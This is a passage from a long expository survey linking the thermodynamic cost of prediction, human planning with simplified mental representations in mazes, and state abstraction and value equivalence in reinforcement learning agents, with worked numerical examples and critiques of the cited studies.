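W_diss = kT ln 2 × [I(sₜ;xₜ) − I(sₜ;xₜ₊₁)].

The first term is the system's memory of the current signal, and the second is its information about the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia". It measures how much of the system's information about the current signal does not help to predict the next.

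This equation covers only the moment when the signal changes. The system usually loses more free energy as it relaxes, so over a whole run the non-predictive information gives a lower limit on the total waste. Non-predictive information also raises Landauer's limit, so a device that erases information while a signal drives it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit erased, plus kT ln 2 for each bit of non-predictive information.

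### A copy of a flipping bit

Suppose the signal is a bit that flips with probability 0.11 at each time step, and the system copies it perfectly. The copy holds 1 bit of information about the current signal. The next signal differs from the copy 11 per cent of the time, which leaves about half a bit of uncertainty, so the copy holds about half a bit of predictive information. Storing the other half bit, which doesn't help predict the next signal, dissipates about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per time step.

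A simple physical copy wastes more than this. Suppose it has two states with energies 7kT apart, and the signal determines which is lower. If the copy has time to settle, it will be in the higher state only about once in 1,100 steps. When the signal flips, the copy is left in the higher state and releases 7kT of heat as it drops to the lower one. The signal flips in 11 per cent of steps, so the average waste is about 0.77kT, or 3.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, per step. The non-predictive information accounts for less than half of that. A more accurate copy of this design needs a larger energy gap and wastes even more.

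Predicting the next signal as well as possible requires an exact record of the current one, so the copy cannot discard the useless half bit and keep the other half. As with the device that never prints two zeros in a row, the memory needed for exact prediction exceeds the predictive information. The copy can waste less only by predicting less well. If it records the current signal wrongly 11 per cent of the time, it holds 0.5 bits about that signal and 0.29 about the next, so the minimum energy the copy must dissipate falls to about 0.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step.

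Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, calculated what share of the total waste the non-predictive information explains when a two-state signal drives a two-state system. For very short time steps and a weak signal, the share is

1 / (1 + κ/k_sys),

where κ is the rate at which the signal switches and k_sys is an average of the system's own switching rates. If the system is ten times faster than the signal, the share is 91 per cent. If it is ten times slower, the share is only 9 per cent. In their calculations, stronger signals never reduced the share below this formula. The limit is therefore a good estimate of the waste for a fast sensor in a slow world, but may be a poor one for a slow sensor.

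### When a memory pays for itself

A system that remembers nothing has no non-predictive information, so saving energy is not in itself a reason to have a memory. In *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, Still (2017) asked what an observer should remember if it can use the information to extract work. In the standard example, Leo Szilard's thought experiment, a box contains a single gas particle. The observer slides a partition into the middle and notes which side the particle is on. The particle can then push the partition towards the empty side, which extracts up to kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat. Recording the side requires at least that much work.

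Now suppose the observer records which third of the box contains the particle. This takes 1.58 bits and costs at least 1.10kT. One time in three the particle is in the middle, which reveals nothing about which side is empty, so the record yields at most 0.46kT on average. The observer loses at least 0.64kT per cycle because it made a distinction it could not use. In general, if X is what the observer measures, Y is what it needs to know to extract work and M is its memory, the loss is at least

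kT ln 2 × [I(X;M) − I(Y;M)].

At a single temperature, the observer can at best break even, either by recording the correct half of the box or by recording nothing. To make a profit, it must record at a low temperature T and extract work at a higher one T′. The most it can gain per cycle is then

k ln 2 × [T′ I(Y;M) − T I(X;M)].

Maximising this expression is the information bottleneck problem with β = T′/T. The two temperatures determine β, which somebody has to choose in other applications. For the walker who remembers morning skies to predict rain, the best memory was empty unless β exceeded about 1.56. An engine with equally informative measurements and its memory at 300 K would have to extract work at a temperature above about 470 K before it was worth remembering anything.

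*Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) introduces such uncertainty by tilting the partition. The observer can measure only the particle's horizontal position, and near the middle that position doesn't determine which side is empty. According to *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023), the best memory ignores all measurements when the temperature ratio is small. When an observer with two memory states does use the measurements, it can assign the uncertain ones to either state at random. This avoids using energy to record useless data, but makes each state a less reliable indicator of which side is empty.

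### Engines in the laboratory

Several laboratories have built engines of this kind. *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025) describes one in which a single electron hops between two tiny metal islands. A detector finds which island the electron is on, a voltage holds it there, and the engine extracts energy by releasing it slowly. Another engine uses a DNA hairpin, a strand that folds back on itself. The hairpin hops between folded and unfolded states while a laser trap pulls on it. *Nonequilibrium work relations for energy and information* (2024) reports that in a version that measures the hairpin repeatedly, the stored measurements contain more information than the work extracted from them, as the second law requires.

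Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2022) report the clearest test of the value of prediction in *Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements*. They held a bead 4 micrometres wide in a laser trap, measured its height every 20 microseconds, and raised the trap whenever random jostling had moved the bead up. The engine stored gravitational energy without pushing the bead. With accurate measurements, it gained about 0.27kT every 0.8 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁻¹⁸ watts.

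They then made the measurements noisier. An engine that used only the latest measurement stopped working when the bead's natural fluctuations were smaller than about 0.7 times the measurement noise, because it kept responding to noise. A second engine combined all past measurements into one running estimate and predicted where the bead would be when the trap moved. It could extract energy at any noise level, and its advantage was greatest near the point where the first engine failed.

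A one-number summary of the past was therefore enough to keep the engine working. But Saha and colleagues measured only the energy gained, and they note that keeping a memory should increase the energy needed to run the controller. Neither this experiment nor the hairpin experiment compared the heat from a driven system with its non-predictive information, so they support the general link between information and energy more than the 2012 equation.

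An engine may be able to extract more energy than it needs to process information if its surroundings supply more than ordinary heat. *Performance limits of information engines* (du Buisson, Sivak and Bechhoefer, 2024) reviews work in which extra random forces shaking the bead make this possible.

### Thermodynamic overfitting

An engine can make a profit from patterns only if it has learned the right ones. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, studied an idealized engine that reads a string of zeros and ones, predicts each symbol and then randomizes it. If the engine gave the symbol a probability p, it gains

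kT ln(2p).

The engine gains 0.59kT from a symbol its model gave 90 per cent probability and loses 1.61kT on one its model gave 10 per cent. The engine whose model gives a string the highest probability therefore harvests the most energy from that string.

They generated 100 symbols from a process with five causal states. For each length n up to 100, they found the engines with one, two and three memory states that harvested the most energy from the first n symbols. None had enough states to represent the true process, so all their models were misspecified. On the training data, engines with more memory always harvested at least as much energy as those with less.

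They then calculated how each engine would perform on new symbols from the same source. The three-state engine had an infinite expected loss when trained on up to about 50 symbols, but with about 100 it came close to the most energy any engine could harvest.

The infinite losses arise because the engine estimates probabilities by counting. With more memory states, there is less data for each one, so it becomes likely that some symbol has never appeared after a particular state. The engine then gives that symbol a probability of zero after that state, and the loss is infinite when the symbol eventually appears there. No real engine could lose infinite energy, since representing a probability of zero would take an infinitely high energy barrier, but it could still lose a large finite amount.

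Boyd and colleagues reduced the problem by counting the energy needed to set up the engine's model as part of the energy it uses. This is mathematically equivalent to adding a constant to every count. Suppose a one has followed some state four times and a zero never has. Adding 1 to both counts gives the zero a probability of one sixth instead of none, and an unexpected zero then takes 1.10kT of energy. The corrected engines performed well on new data. Boyd and colleagues suggest that physical energy requirements can therefore favour models that generalize, but they chose the form and strength of this requirement themselves. The examples also come from calculations on a few small processes, so the figure of 50 symbols has no wider significance.

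### Longer forecasts and agents that act

The 2012 equation concerns only the next moment, and a memory that wastes little energy may predict poorly further ahead. Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2013), in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing*, modelled receptors that bind a chemical whose concentration rises and falls in a regular cycle. Very fast receptors follow the concentration closely, waste almost no energy and are best for short forecasts. For forecasts more than about a fifth of a cycle ahead, slower receptors predict better, and the speed that predicts best can be the one that wastes the most energy.

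A fast receptor measures the current concentration but not whether it is rising or falling. Suppose the cycle lasts 24 hours and a slow receptor lags three hours behind. If the concentration was high three hours ago, it will be low nine hours from now, so the outdated reading gives a clear forecast. A lagging reading helps only if the signal's past contains information about its future that its present value does not. It would not help with the flipping bit, whose future depends only on its current value.

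The assumption that the system does not affect the signal is a more serious restriction, because an agent uses a world model partly to predict the results of its own actions. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, removed the assumption. In each round, an agent with memory M outputs an action A, and the environment returns a percept S. The most energy the agent can extract per round is, on average,

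kT ln 2 × [H(A|M) − H(S|M)].

The agent therefore gains by receiving percepts it can predict from its memory and by producing actions that can't be inferred from its memory. If its actions don't affect its percepts, it can do both, and the most efficient agents are predictive. If they do, remembering an action may help the agent predict the result, but it also makes the action less random.

In one of their examples, action 0 always produces percept 0, while action 1 produces either percept with equal probability. An agent that picks 0 about 71 per cent of the time and immediately forgets its choice can gain 0.27 × kT ln 2 per round. If it remembered its choice, it would predict the percept better but lose 0.29 × kT ln 2 per round. Fiderer and colleagues conclude that predictive agents are generally inefficient in such loops, and that efficient ones must balance prediction against forgetting.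 The link between efficiency and prediction therefore holds for a passive sensor, but does not necessarily hold for an agent that acts on its environment, which is the kind that most needs a world model.

### Do these costs shape brains and cells?

Still and colleagues argued that energy efficiency requires prediction "on all scales", from organisms to single molecules. *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (2022) raises the possibility that evolution selects sensors for this reason. One objection is that real brains and computers use far more energy than these limits require.

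For brains, the figures support the objection. According to *Information thermodynamics* (Karbowski, 2024), sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 100,000kT, and learning one bit takes a synapse about 5 million kT. Remembering half a bit of non-predictive information takes at least 0.35kT. That is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the energy needed to send a bit, so a brain would save almost nothing by eliminating this minimum.

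A brain still uses energy on useless information, for a simpler reason. If every bit takes 100,000 kT to send, leaving out a useless one saves 100,000 kT. A brain that needs a certain amount of predictive information should therefore obtain it with as few bits as possible, as in the information bottleneck method. Karbowski suggests that high energy requirements probably explain why only a small fraction of neurons are active at once. This argument does not depend on the 2012 result, but it assumes that energy use rises with the number of bits.

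That assumption can fail in a cell. *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (2023) models how the bacterium *E. coli* predicts changes in the concentration of a chemical as it swims, using a total of 10,000 receptor and signalling molecules. Because the cell's supply of proteins is limited, the design that predicts best stores more information about the past than its predictions require, and so falls short of the bottleneck bound. It moves closer to the bound when more molecules are available. Much of the energy use also has little to do with individual signals. *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) reports that responding to a sudden change takes only about 10 per cent of the energy that *E. coli* uses to keep its sensing system running.

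The case for the principle is stronger for single molecules. Fiderer and colleagues note that ribosomes, which build proteins, use energy within a factor of ten of Landauer's limit to decode genetic information. Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, report that one part of the enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's main fuel, can approach 100 per cent efficiency. Wasting 0.35kT could matter to such a machine. But one molecule of ATP supplies about 20kT, so the half bit wastes less than 2 per cent of that energy. Kinesin, a motor protein that hauls cargo around the cell, dissipates most of the energy it receives, and Brown and Sivak explain that this keeps it moving in the right direction. Evidently, even machines this small have not always evolved to be as efficient as possible.

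The limits hold at every scale, but they are likely to influence a design only when fractions of kT are a noticeable part of its energy budget. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction Under Dissipative Adaptation*, argues that this happens when a structure can harvest barely enough energy to maintain itself. Such tight margins should become more common as new structures live on the energy left by earlier ones, much as life on Earth lives on sunlight. This could plausibly explain where pressure to predict comes from. Ueltzhöffer proposed simulations to test the idea but did not run them.

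## People planning in mazes: simplified models under limited thought

People planning a route are limited by time and attention, and seldom by energy. A visitor who used a map to compare every possible way to the station in an unfamiliar town would probably miss the train. It is therefore sensible to ignore most streets, even if the chosen route is sometimes slower.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a rational way of deciding has to suit both a person's surroundings and their mental limits. He proposed satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. As Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis*, later researchers often invoked bounded rationality without saying exactly which mental limits they meant, so countless mechanisms could fit. John Anderson's rational analysis (1990) was more precise. It derived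 behaviour from people's goals and surroundings, but it assumed as few mental limits as possible and so could not explain the errors that such limits cause.

Lieder and Griffiths took a stricter standard from artificial intelligence, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would perform better on the same machine. Resource-rational analysis applies this standard to people. A researcher specifies the task, the environment and the person's mental resources, works out the best strategy those resources allow, and compares it with what people do. Unlike perfect rationality, which is out of reach for most real problems, this standard is always attainable because it only considers strategies that a given mind can run.

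### Paying to depart from habit

One way to put a price on thinking is to measure how far it moves people from what they would have done without it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a decision-maker who trades utility against this cost. In its usual form, the agent maximises

E[U] − (1/β) D(p ‖ p₀).

Here p₀ is the default policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent would act out of habit, and p is the policy it adopts after thinking. E[U] is the average utility under p, D is the relative entropy of p from p₀ in natural logarithms, and 1/β is the price of each unit. The best policy is

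p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is near zero the agent follows its habits, and when β is very large it always picks the best action.

Suppose a commuter takes the main road nine days in ten out of habit, but today the back road would save 5 minutes. If β is 0.5 per minute, each bit of departure from habit carries a penalty of about 1.4 minutes. Choosing the back road with certainty is a departure of 3.3 bits, and the penalty of 4.6 minutes nearly cancels the 5 minutes saved. The formula instead gives the back road a probability of 58 per cent. This saves 2.9 minutes on average with a penalty of 1.4, a net gain of 1.5 minutes.

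*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) gives a reason for using relative entropy to measure the effort of deciding. A diner can choose a restaurant directly, or choose a neighbourhood and then a restaurant within it. If the total effort must be the same either way, relative entropy is the only measure that fits. This condition is mathematically convenient but doubtful for people, who often split a problem into steps because that makes it easier.

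An agent that meets many different situations can also choose its default policy. The best default is its own average behaviour, and the average divergence from that default then equals the mutual information between the situation and the action. The trade-off between this information and utility is the one behind the rate-distortion function, with lost utility as the distortion. Christopher Sims introduced it to economics in 2003 as "rational inattention", to describe people who cannot follow every price and must choose what to notice.

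In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) applies this to a shopper and recovers the textbook consumer as β grows without limit. Bhandari proves that shoppers with limited capacity also buy less of a good when its price rises, even after compensation for the lost income. Economists usually treat such regularities in demand as consequences of careful choice, but this one follows from the exponential rule, so observing it is poor evidence that shoppers think hard.

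A player with limited information can also do better by giving a vaguer answer. Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a game with photographs of 12 kinds of animal. Naming the exact kind ("Rottweiler") earns $1, the category ("dog") 80 cents, and the broad class ("mammal") 60 cents. Identifying the exact kind takes 3.6 bits of information. A player with only 2.6 bits can always name the right category, but would have to guess between two exact kinds and earn 50 cents on average.

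In a test of the idea, 11 people, including the lead author, each completed 3,600 trials judging the roundness of ellipses hidden among moving dots. The payments followed the same pattern. As the theory predicts, people changed how precisely they answered as the dots became harder to read or the time limit fell from 5 seconds to 0.45. However, they did not reach the maximum efficiency the theory allows.

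### Leaving obstacles out of a maze

A planner has to decide which parts of a problem to represent before it can choose an action. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022. They call a simplified version of a task a construal. In their mazes, a construal keeps some of the obstacles and treats the others as if they were not there. Its value is

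V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles kept. Each step costs 1, and so does each obstacle.

Imagine a grid whose start and goal are in the same row, six steps apart. Obstacle A stands across the row between them. Going round the top of A would take 8 steps, but obstacle C fills the gap between A and the upper edge of the grid. Going round the bottom takes 10 steps. Obstacle B is right beside the start, on the side away from the goal. A planner who forgets an obstacle may walk into it and push against it forever. Ho and colleagues discounted each later step by 1 per cent, so this costs the equivalent of 100 steps. Ignoring the small effect of discounting on short journeys, the main construals have these values:

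| Obstacles kept | Plan | Outcome in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight ahead | Stuck at A | −100 |
| A | Round the top | Stuck at C | −101 |
| A and C | Round the bottom | Goal in 10 steps | −12 |
| A, B and C | Round the bottom | Goal in 10 steps | −13 |

B touches the start, but the best construal leaves it out because no good route passes it. The final route never goes near C, but the construal keeps C because a planner who forgot it would choose the wrong route. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares this approach with value equivalence in artificial intelligence, where an inaccurate model can still support good plans.

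Ho and colleagues assumed that people choose construals with probabilities proportional to exp(V/0.1). In the small maze, this gives B about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being included in the construal. They predicted how much attention people would give an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that include it.

### What people noticed and remembered

The main experiments used 12 mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with seven obstacles and a fixed cross in the middle. Participants moved a dot to the goal with the arrow keys, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. In some versions the obstacles vanished at the first move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance.

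Four more "critical" mazes contained obstacles like C, which affect the choice of route but lie far from the chosen route. After these mazes, half of the participants saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to say which was correct. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles one at a time with the mouse while planning. Ho and colleagues preregistered their predictions and analysed data from a total of 825 people.

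| Mazes | Measure | Participants | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 original | Awareness, from 0 to 1 | 161 | +0.13 |
| 12 original, planned in advance | Awareness, from 0 to 1 | 162 | +0.12 |
| 4 critical | Awareness, from 0 to 1 | 78 | +0.18 |
| 4 critical | Correct location recalled | 78 | Odds multiplied by 1.9 |
| 12 original | Obstacle uncovered with mouse | 167 | Odds multiplied by 2.0 |
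| 4 critical | Obstacle uncovered with mouse | 179 | Odds multiplied by 2.2 |

People might remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they moved past it, not because they planned around it. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns for the same lengths of time to new participants who were only waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. After adjusting for what these groups remembered, the model still predicted recall in the critical mazes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.58, down from 0.65). Its coefficient for people's confidence in their answers fell by more than half, from 0.104 to 0.039, so seeing the maze and moving through it explain much of the model's link to confidence.

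They also compared the construal model with ten other predictors. Two came from search methods that try out promising routes in the full maze, and others measured features such as an obstacle's distance from the start or from the path. To measure each predictor's contribution, they removed it from a combined model and recorded how much the fit worsened. In the first experiment, removing an obstacle's distance from the path worsened the fit score by 1,080 points, while removing the construal model worsened it by 499. For awareness in the critical mazes, removing distance from the path worsened the score by 72 points, and removing the construal model worsened it by 484.

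In ordinary mazes, people mostly notice what is near their path, though the construal model explains some of what they notice beyond that. The critical mazes are better evidence for the theory because they separate usefulness from nearness. But a strong correlation with the best construal doesn't establish that people "optimally balance" complexity and utility, as Ho and colleagues put it, because people could attend to useful obstacles more than useless ones and still be well short of the optimum.

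In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of Ho's datasets and ran a new eye-tracking experiment. They found one consistent departure from the optimum: people who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, whether or not those neighbours mattered. People also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. The researchers then averaged the predictions of Ho's model over obstacles within three squares of each other, treating attention like a spotlight that cannot light up one obstacle alone. This improved the fit in all three datasets, though in the new experiment only when relevant obstacles lay on both sides.

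Surprisingly, people finished faster on trials where their awareness differed more from Ho's ideal. The researchers suggest that the layout of the mazes may partly explain this. Nearly everyone solved the mazes, so the task could show little about how much harm a poor construal does.

### Breaking a journey into parts

A planner can also simplify a problem by dividing it. Someone walking from work to a post office they rarely visit might first plan a route to a familiar café, then a route from there. In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) calculated how much work this can save. In one open grid, a search that spread out evenly from the start examined 49 squares before it reached the goal, but only 26 with a well-placed subgoal on the way. A search that favoured squares closer to the goal examined 28 squares without a subgoal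 and 13 with one.

The best subgoals minimise the length of the route plus the time spent searching, averaged over all the journeys a person might have to make. Which subgoals are best depends on how the person searches. For example, a subgoal makes a random walk slower, because the walker would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. They had 806 people each learn one of 30 small networks of places by travelling around it, then asked which places they would use as subgoals. Among theories that derive subgoals from some purpose, the one based on search costs matched the answers best. But a simple rule did even better by picking the places that lie on the largest number of shortest routes between other places.

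The 2020 version had also failed to explain one earlier result. When people were asked where to put a bus stop, they chose the places that connect two halves of a network, but the model found no subgoal that would save effort there. Correa and colleagues suggested that placing a bus stop may be a different task from planning, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

### Working out what a driver ignored

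If a construal affects what people do, an observer may be able to infer it from their actions. Most methods for learning people's goals from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assume that the person sees everything that matters. If a driver crosses a patch of ice without noticing it, such a method might infer that the driver likes ice.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed instead that the driver's goals are known but what the driver attends to is unknown. They extended Ho's model with biases that make a driver more or less likely to represent certain kinds of object. They then searched for the biases that make the observed driving most probable, summing over all the construals the driver might have used.

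The researchers first simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice that made a car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered biases about ice and cones well but those about parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias. In one layout, the researchers also tried a standard inverse method, which could fit the driving only by adding a reward for visiting ice. The resulting driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of the two icy patches that the original had used about equally.

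They then simulated drivers in ten scenes from recorded traffic, where all the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Each simulated driver could attend to only one other vehicle, and biases about the vehicles' relative motion influenced which one. The method reliably recovered these biases for 215 drivers, from about 12 minutes of driving each. The same kind of model was used to generate the drivers and to interpret them, so the tests show that inference is possible when the model is right. Nobody has checked the method against human drivers, who also change what they attend to during a trip.

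### Can any behaviour look optimal?

A researcher who can choose both the goals and the mental limits has a lot of freedom. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, the cognitive scientists Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". They wrote that, as a result, the limits researchers assume for different mental abilities often have nothing in common.

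The small maze illustrates the danger. If remembering an obstacle carries a penalty of one step, a person who remembers B has made a mistake. But a researcher could make the same behaviour optimal by adding a penalty for ignoring things close to the start. The spotlight of attention could be added to the theory in the same way. Choosing penalties to fit the errors of a sensory code creates the same problem, and in both cases it helps to fix the penalties beforehand.

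Ho and colleagues set the penalty for keeping an obstacle in mind at one step and registered their predictions before collecting the data. People could easily have forgotten obstacles like C, which lay far from their routes, and that would have counted against the theory. Ho and colleagues' later models are weaker evidence because they had four noise settings adjusted to each set of results. A particular model with fixed penalties is therefore testable, even if the general idea that people use their resources well is not. When a model fails, researchers can keep the general idea and look for a different limit.

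### Choosing a simplification without the full model

Seven obstacles can be kept or dropped in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Ho and colleagues' program made a plan for every combination and tested each plan in the complete maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would have been much quicker. Ho and colleagues explicitly offered a standard for judging construals and left open how people find them. But a theory of limited thought needs to explain how, because an agent that must consult the full model to choose a simple one has saved no computation. If the agent instead uses a simplified method to choose, it seems to need a way of choosing that method too.

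An agent can learn from experience which details usually matter, which spreads the effort of finding out over many tasks. A commuter who has crossed the same town for years knows its useful landmarks without comparing every possible set. Cues that take little computation may also be enough. Correa and colleagues suggest that people could find good subgoals by noting which places they often pass through, and attention to one part of a scene could serve as a rough first filter. Another proposal is to look for the best plan within a fixed time. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) object that learned values do not transfer easily to new tasks, and that an agent may waste time evaluating simplifications it then discards.

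In one proposal, the planner builds its construal, or simplified model of the maze, while planning. It starts with almost no obstacles in mind, imagines following a route, and looks at the real scene just ahead of its imagined position. If something is in the way, the planner adds it to the model and plans again from there. It may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

In the small maze, such a planner heads straight for the goal, discovers A, tries the top, discovers C, and goes round the bottom. It never considers B and never compares two construals. If it tries the bottom first, it never needs C either. Across 40 randomly generated mazes, this method kept fewer obstacles on average than Ho's, and it gave the best overall result for most combinations of penalties on memory and computation. Representing everything was better, though, when the penalty on memory was low and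 the penalty on computation was high.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed Ho's data. The two models predicted recall in the critical mazes almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for Chen's and 0.93 for Ho's. Chen's model was clearly better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse (0.88 against 0.65 in the original mazes, and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical ones).

A new experiment distinguished the theories more clearly. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through obstacles, and then had to remember where the obstacles were. Ho's model assigns no value to obstacles that were certain to deflect the ball but didn't affect which bucket it landed in, and a high value to obstacles that could change the bucket but were in the ball's way only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. With settings carried over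 from an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, while Ho's had −0.65.

Defenders of the approach ask for risky predictions like this one, and the optimal construal's prediction was wrong. The result also makes it plausible again that people notice obstacles as a by-product of trying out routes, an explanation Ho and colleagues had tried to rule out. The result is less damaging for mazes than for falling balls, because predicting a ball's path requires following it through every collision, whereas a person planning a route can choose where to go.

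Building a model as one goes avoids the regress because the planner follows a fixed rule, "look where you are about to go", without stopping to evaluate it. How well the rule works depends on the surroundings. In both of Chen and colleagues' tasks, people could see the whole scene while they planned, and objects affected only what was next to them. Outside such tasks, a traveller who imagines reaching a locked gate can add the gate to the plan, but looking around the gate won't reveal that the key is at home.

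## Artificial agents: what planning lets a model drop and what general competence makes it keep

Designers of artificial agents also have to decide what a model can ignore. Unlike psychologists who study people in mazes, they can write down an agent's actions and rewards exactly. This lets them prove which details the agent's model can drop without making its plans worse, and which it must keep for the agent to achieve many different goals.

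### States that can share a description

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building earns a point for each parcel it brings to the right floor. Its camera records the lift and a lobby screen that shows films. The screen never affects the lift, the parcels or the points. Two states of the building that differ only in the image on the screen are bisimilar, meaning that for every action they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states.

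One can find the groups by sorting the states by their rewards and then repeatedly splitting them, as the gambler did with the urn states. Bisimulation is thus Kemeny and Snell's lumpability with actions and rewards added. The best plan for the groups is also a best plan for the detailed states, so a robot that plans with the groups loses no reward.

Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, describe bisimulation as one of the strictest kinds of state abstraction. It preserves the effects of every action, including actions no sensible agent would take. If a robot would fall on wet stairs, bisimulation treats wet and dry stairs as different states, even if the robot always takes the lift.

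### Models that are wrong in harmless ways

A planner compares policies by working out how much reward each would earn. It starts with a rough estimate v of what each state is worth and improves it with a calculation called a Bellman update:

new v(s) = average of [r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here A is the action the policy chooses in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Repeating the update brings any starting estimate to the policy's true value.

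The planner uses its model only to calculate these averages. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) therefore call two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy in a chosen set and every function v in another chosen set.

Suppose the robot gets into the lift, and other passengers' calls take it to floor 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. If those floors are worth 0, 5 and 10 points to the robot, the average is 5. A model in which the lift always goes to floor 2 also gives 5. So does a model in which the lift goes to floor 1 or 3 with equal probability. Both models are false, but either is good enough for a robot that uses only these values. With a different parcel, the floors might be worth 0, 0 and 10 points. The true average is then 2, while the false models give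 0 and 5 respectively. Only the true probabilities give the right averages for both parcels.

The same thing happens in larger worlds. With 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 probabilities that can vary freely. Each new function, tested with all five actions, fixes up to 100 of them, so 19 well-chosen functions leave only the true model. Grimm and colleagues proved that requiring equivalence for all policies and all functions always leaves only the true model. If the agent cannot represent that model, none of the models it can represent qualifies.

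Value equivalence therefore saves memory only for an agent that can do without some policies and functions, as the delivery robot can. If none of the robot's policies depends on the film in the lobby, their values don't either, so its model never has to predict the film. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that classical methods of learning a model may include such irrelevant features in the model because they ignore how the agent will use it.

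Grimm and colleagues also proved that choosing the model with the most accurate predictions can mean passing over one that would allow perfect planning. Suppose the robot's model can track either the screen, which cycles through eight images, or the lift, which alternates between two floors, but not both. Tracking the screen removes 3 bits of uncertainty per step and tracking the lift removes only 1, so minimising relative entropy selects the screen, even though the robot only needs the lift to plan. The salamander made the same mistake when it used its only bit to track a swaying plant.

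MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, was an early success for models built around planning. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules. Its designers trained its internal model to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not to reconstruct the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues say that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero and other programs.

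### Choosing a simpler world to learn

An agent may be too limited to learn even an exactly value-equivalent model. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) asked which approximate model such an agent should try to learn. They used rate-distortion theory to compress a whole environment instead of a single observation. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the true environment and the simplified one, over all states and the chosen policies and functions. The rate is the amount of information the simplified environment carries about the true one.

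In the value-equivalent sampling algorithm, an agent starts with beliefs about which environment it might be in. Before each episode, it works out the best compression for those beliefs, draws one possible environment at random and replaces it with a simplified version. It then follows the best plan for the simplified version and updates its beliefs. In posterior sampling, an older method, the agent plans for the environment it drew, and so keeps trying to learn every detail.

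For an agent that can acquire an amount of information R, the expected total regret over K episodes of H steps is at most

√(ΓKR) + 2KH√D(R),

where D(R) is the lowest average distortion possible with that much information. The number Γ limits the squared regret in an episode for each unit of information the agent gains. The first term is the regret from learning. It grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term is the lasting price of planning in a simplified world. If an episode has 10 steps worth up to 1 point each and √D(R) is 0.01, this price is at most 0.2 points per episode. A larger capacity reduces the second term but increases the first, because the agent has more to learn.

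Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the idea with an agent that plays many games at once, where the *n*th game gives a reward of at most 1/*n* per step. An agent that uses posterior sampling tries to master every game, while a bounded agent should learn only the first few. This is sensible, but the rewards from the skipped games may add up. With 10,000 games, the first 100 offer at most 5.2 points per step in total, and the other 9,900 offer at most 4.6.

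Two gaps remain between these bounds and a working agent. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a single Γ holds for every episode and leave the proof to later work. Their algorithm also requires an agent to have beliefs about complete environments before choosing how to simplify them, so an agent too small to hold one complete environment could not run it. Ho's theory of construals faced the same difficulty.

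### Does a good controller need a model?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has a model and asked how small that model can be. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, suggests that nothing can control its surroundings well without a model of them.

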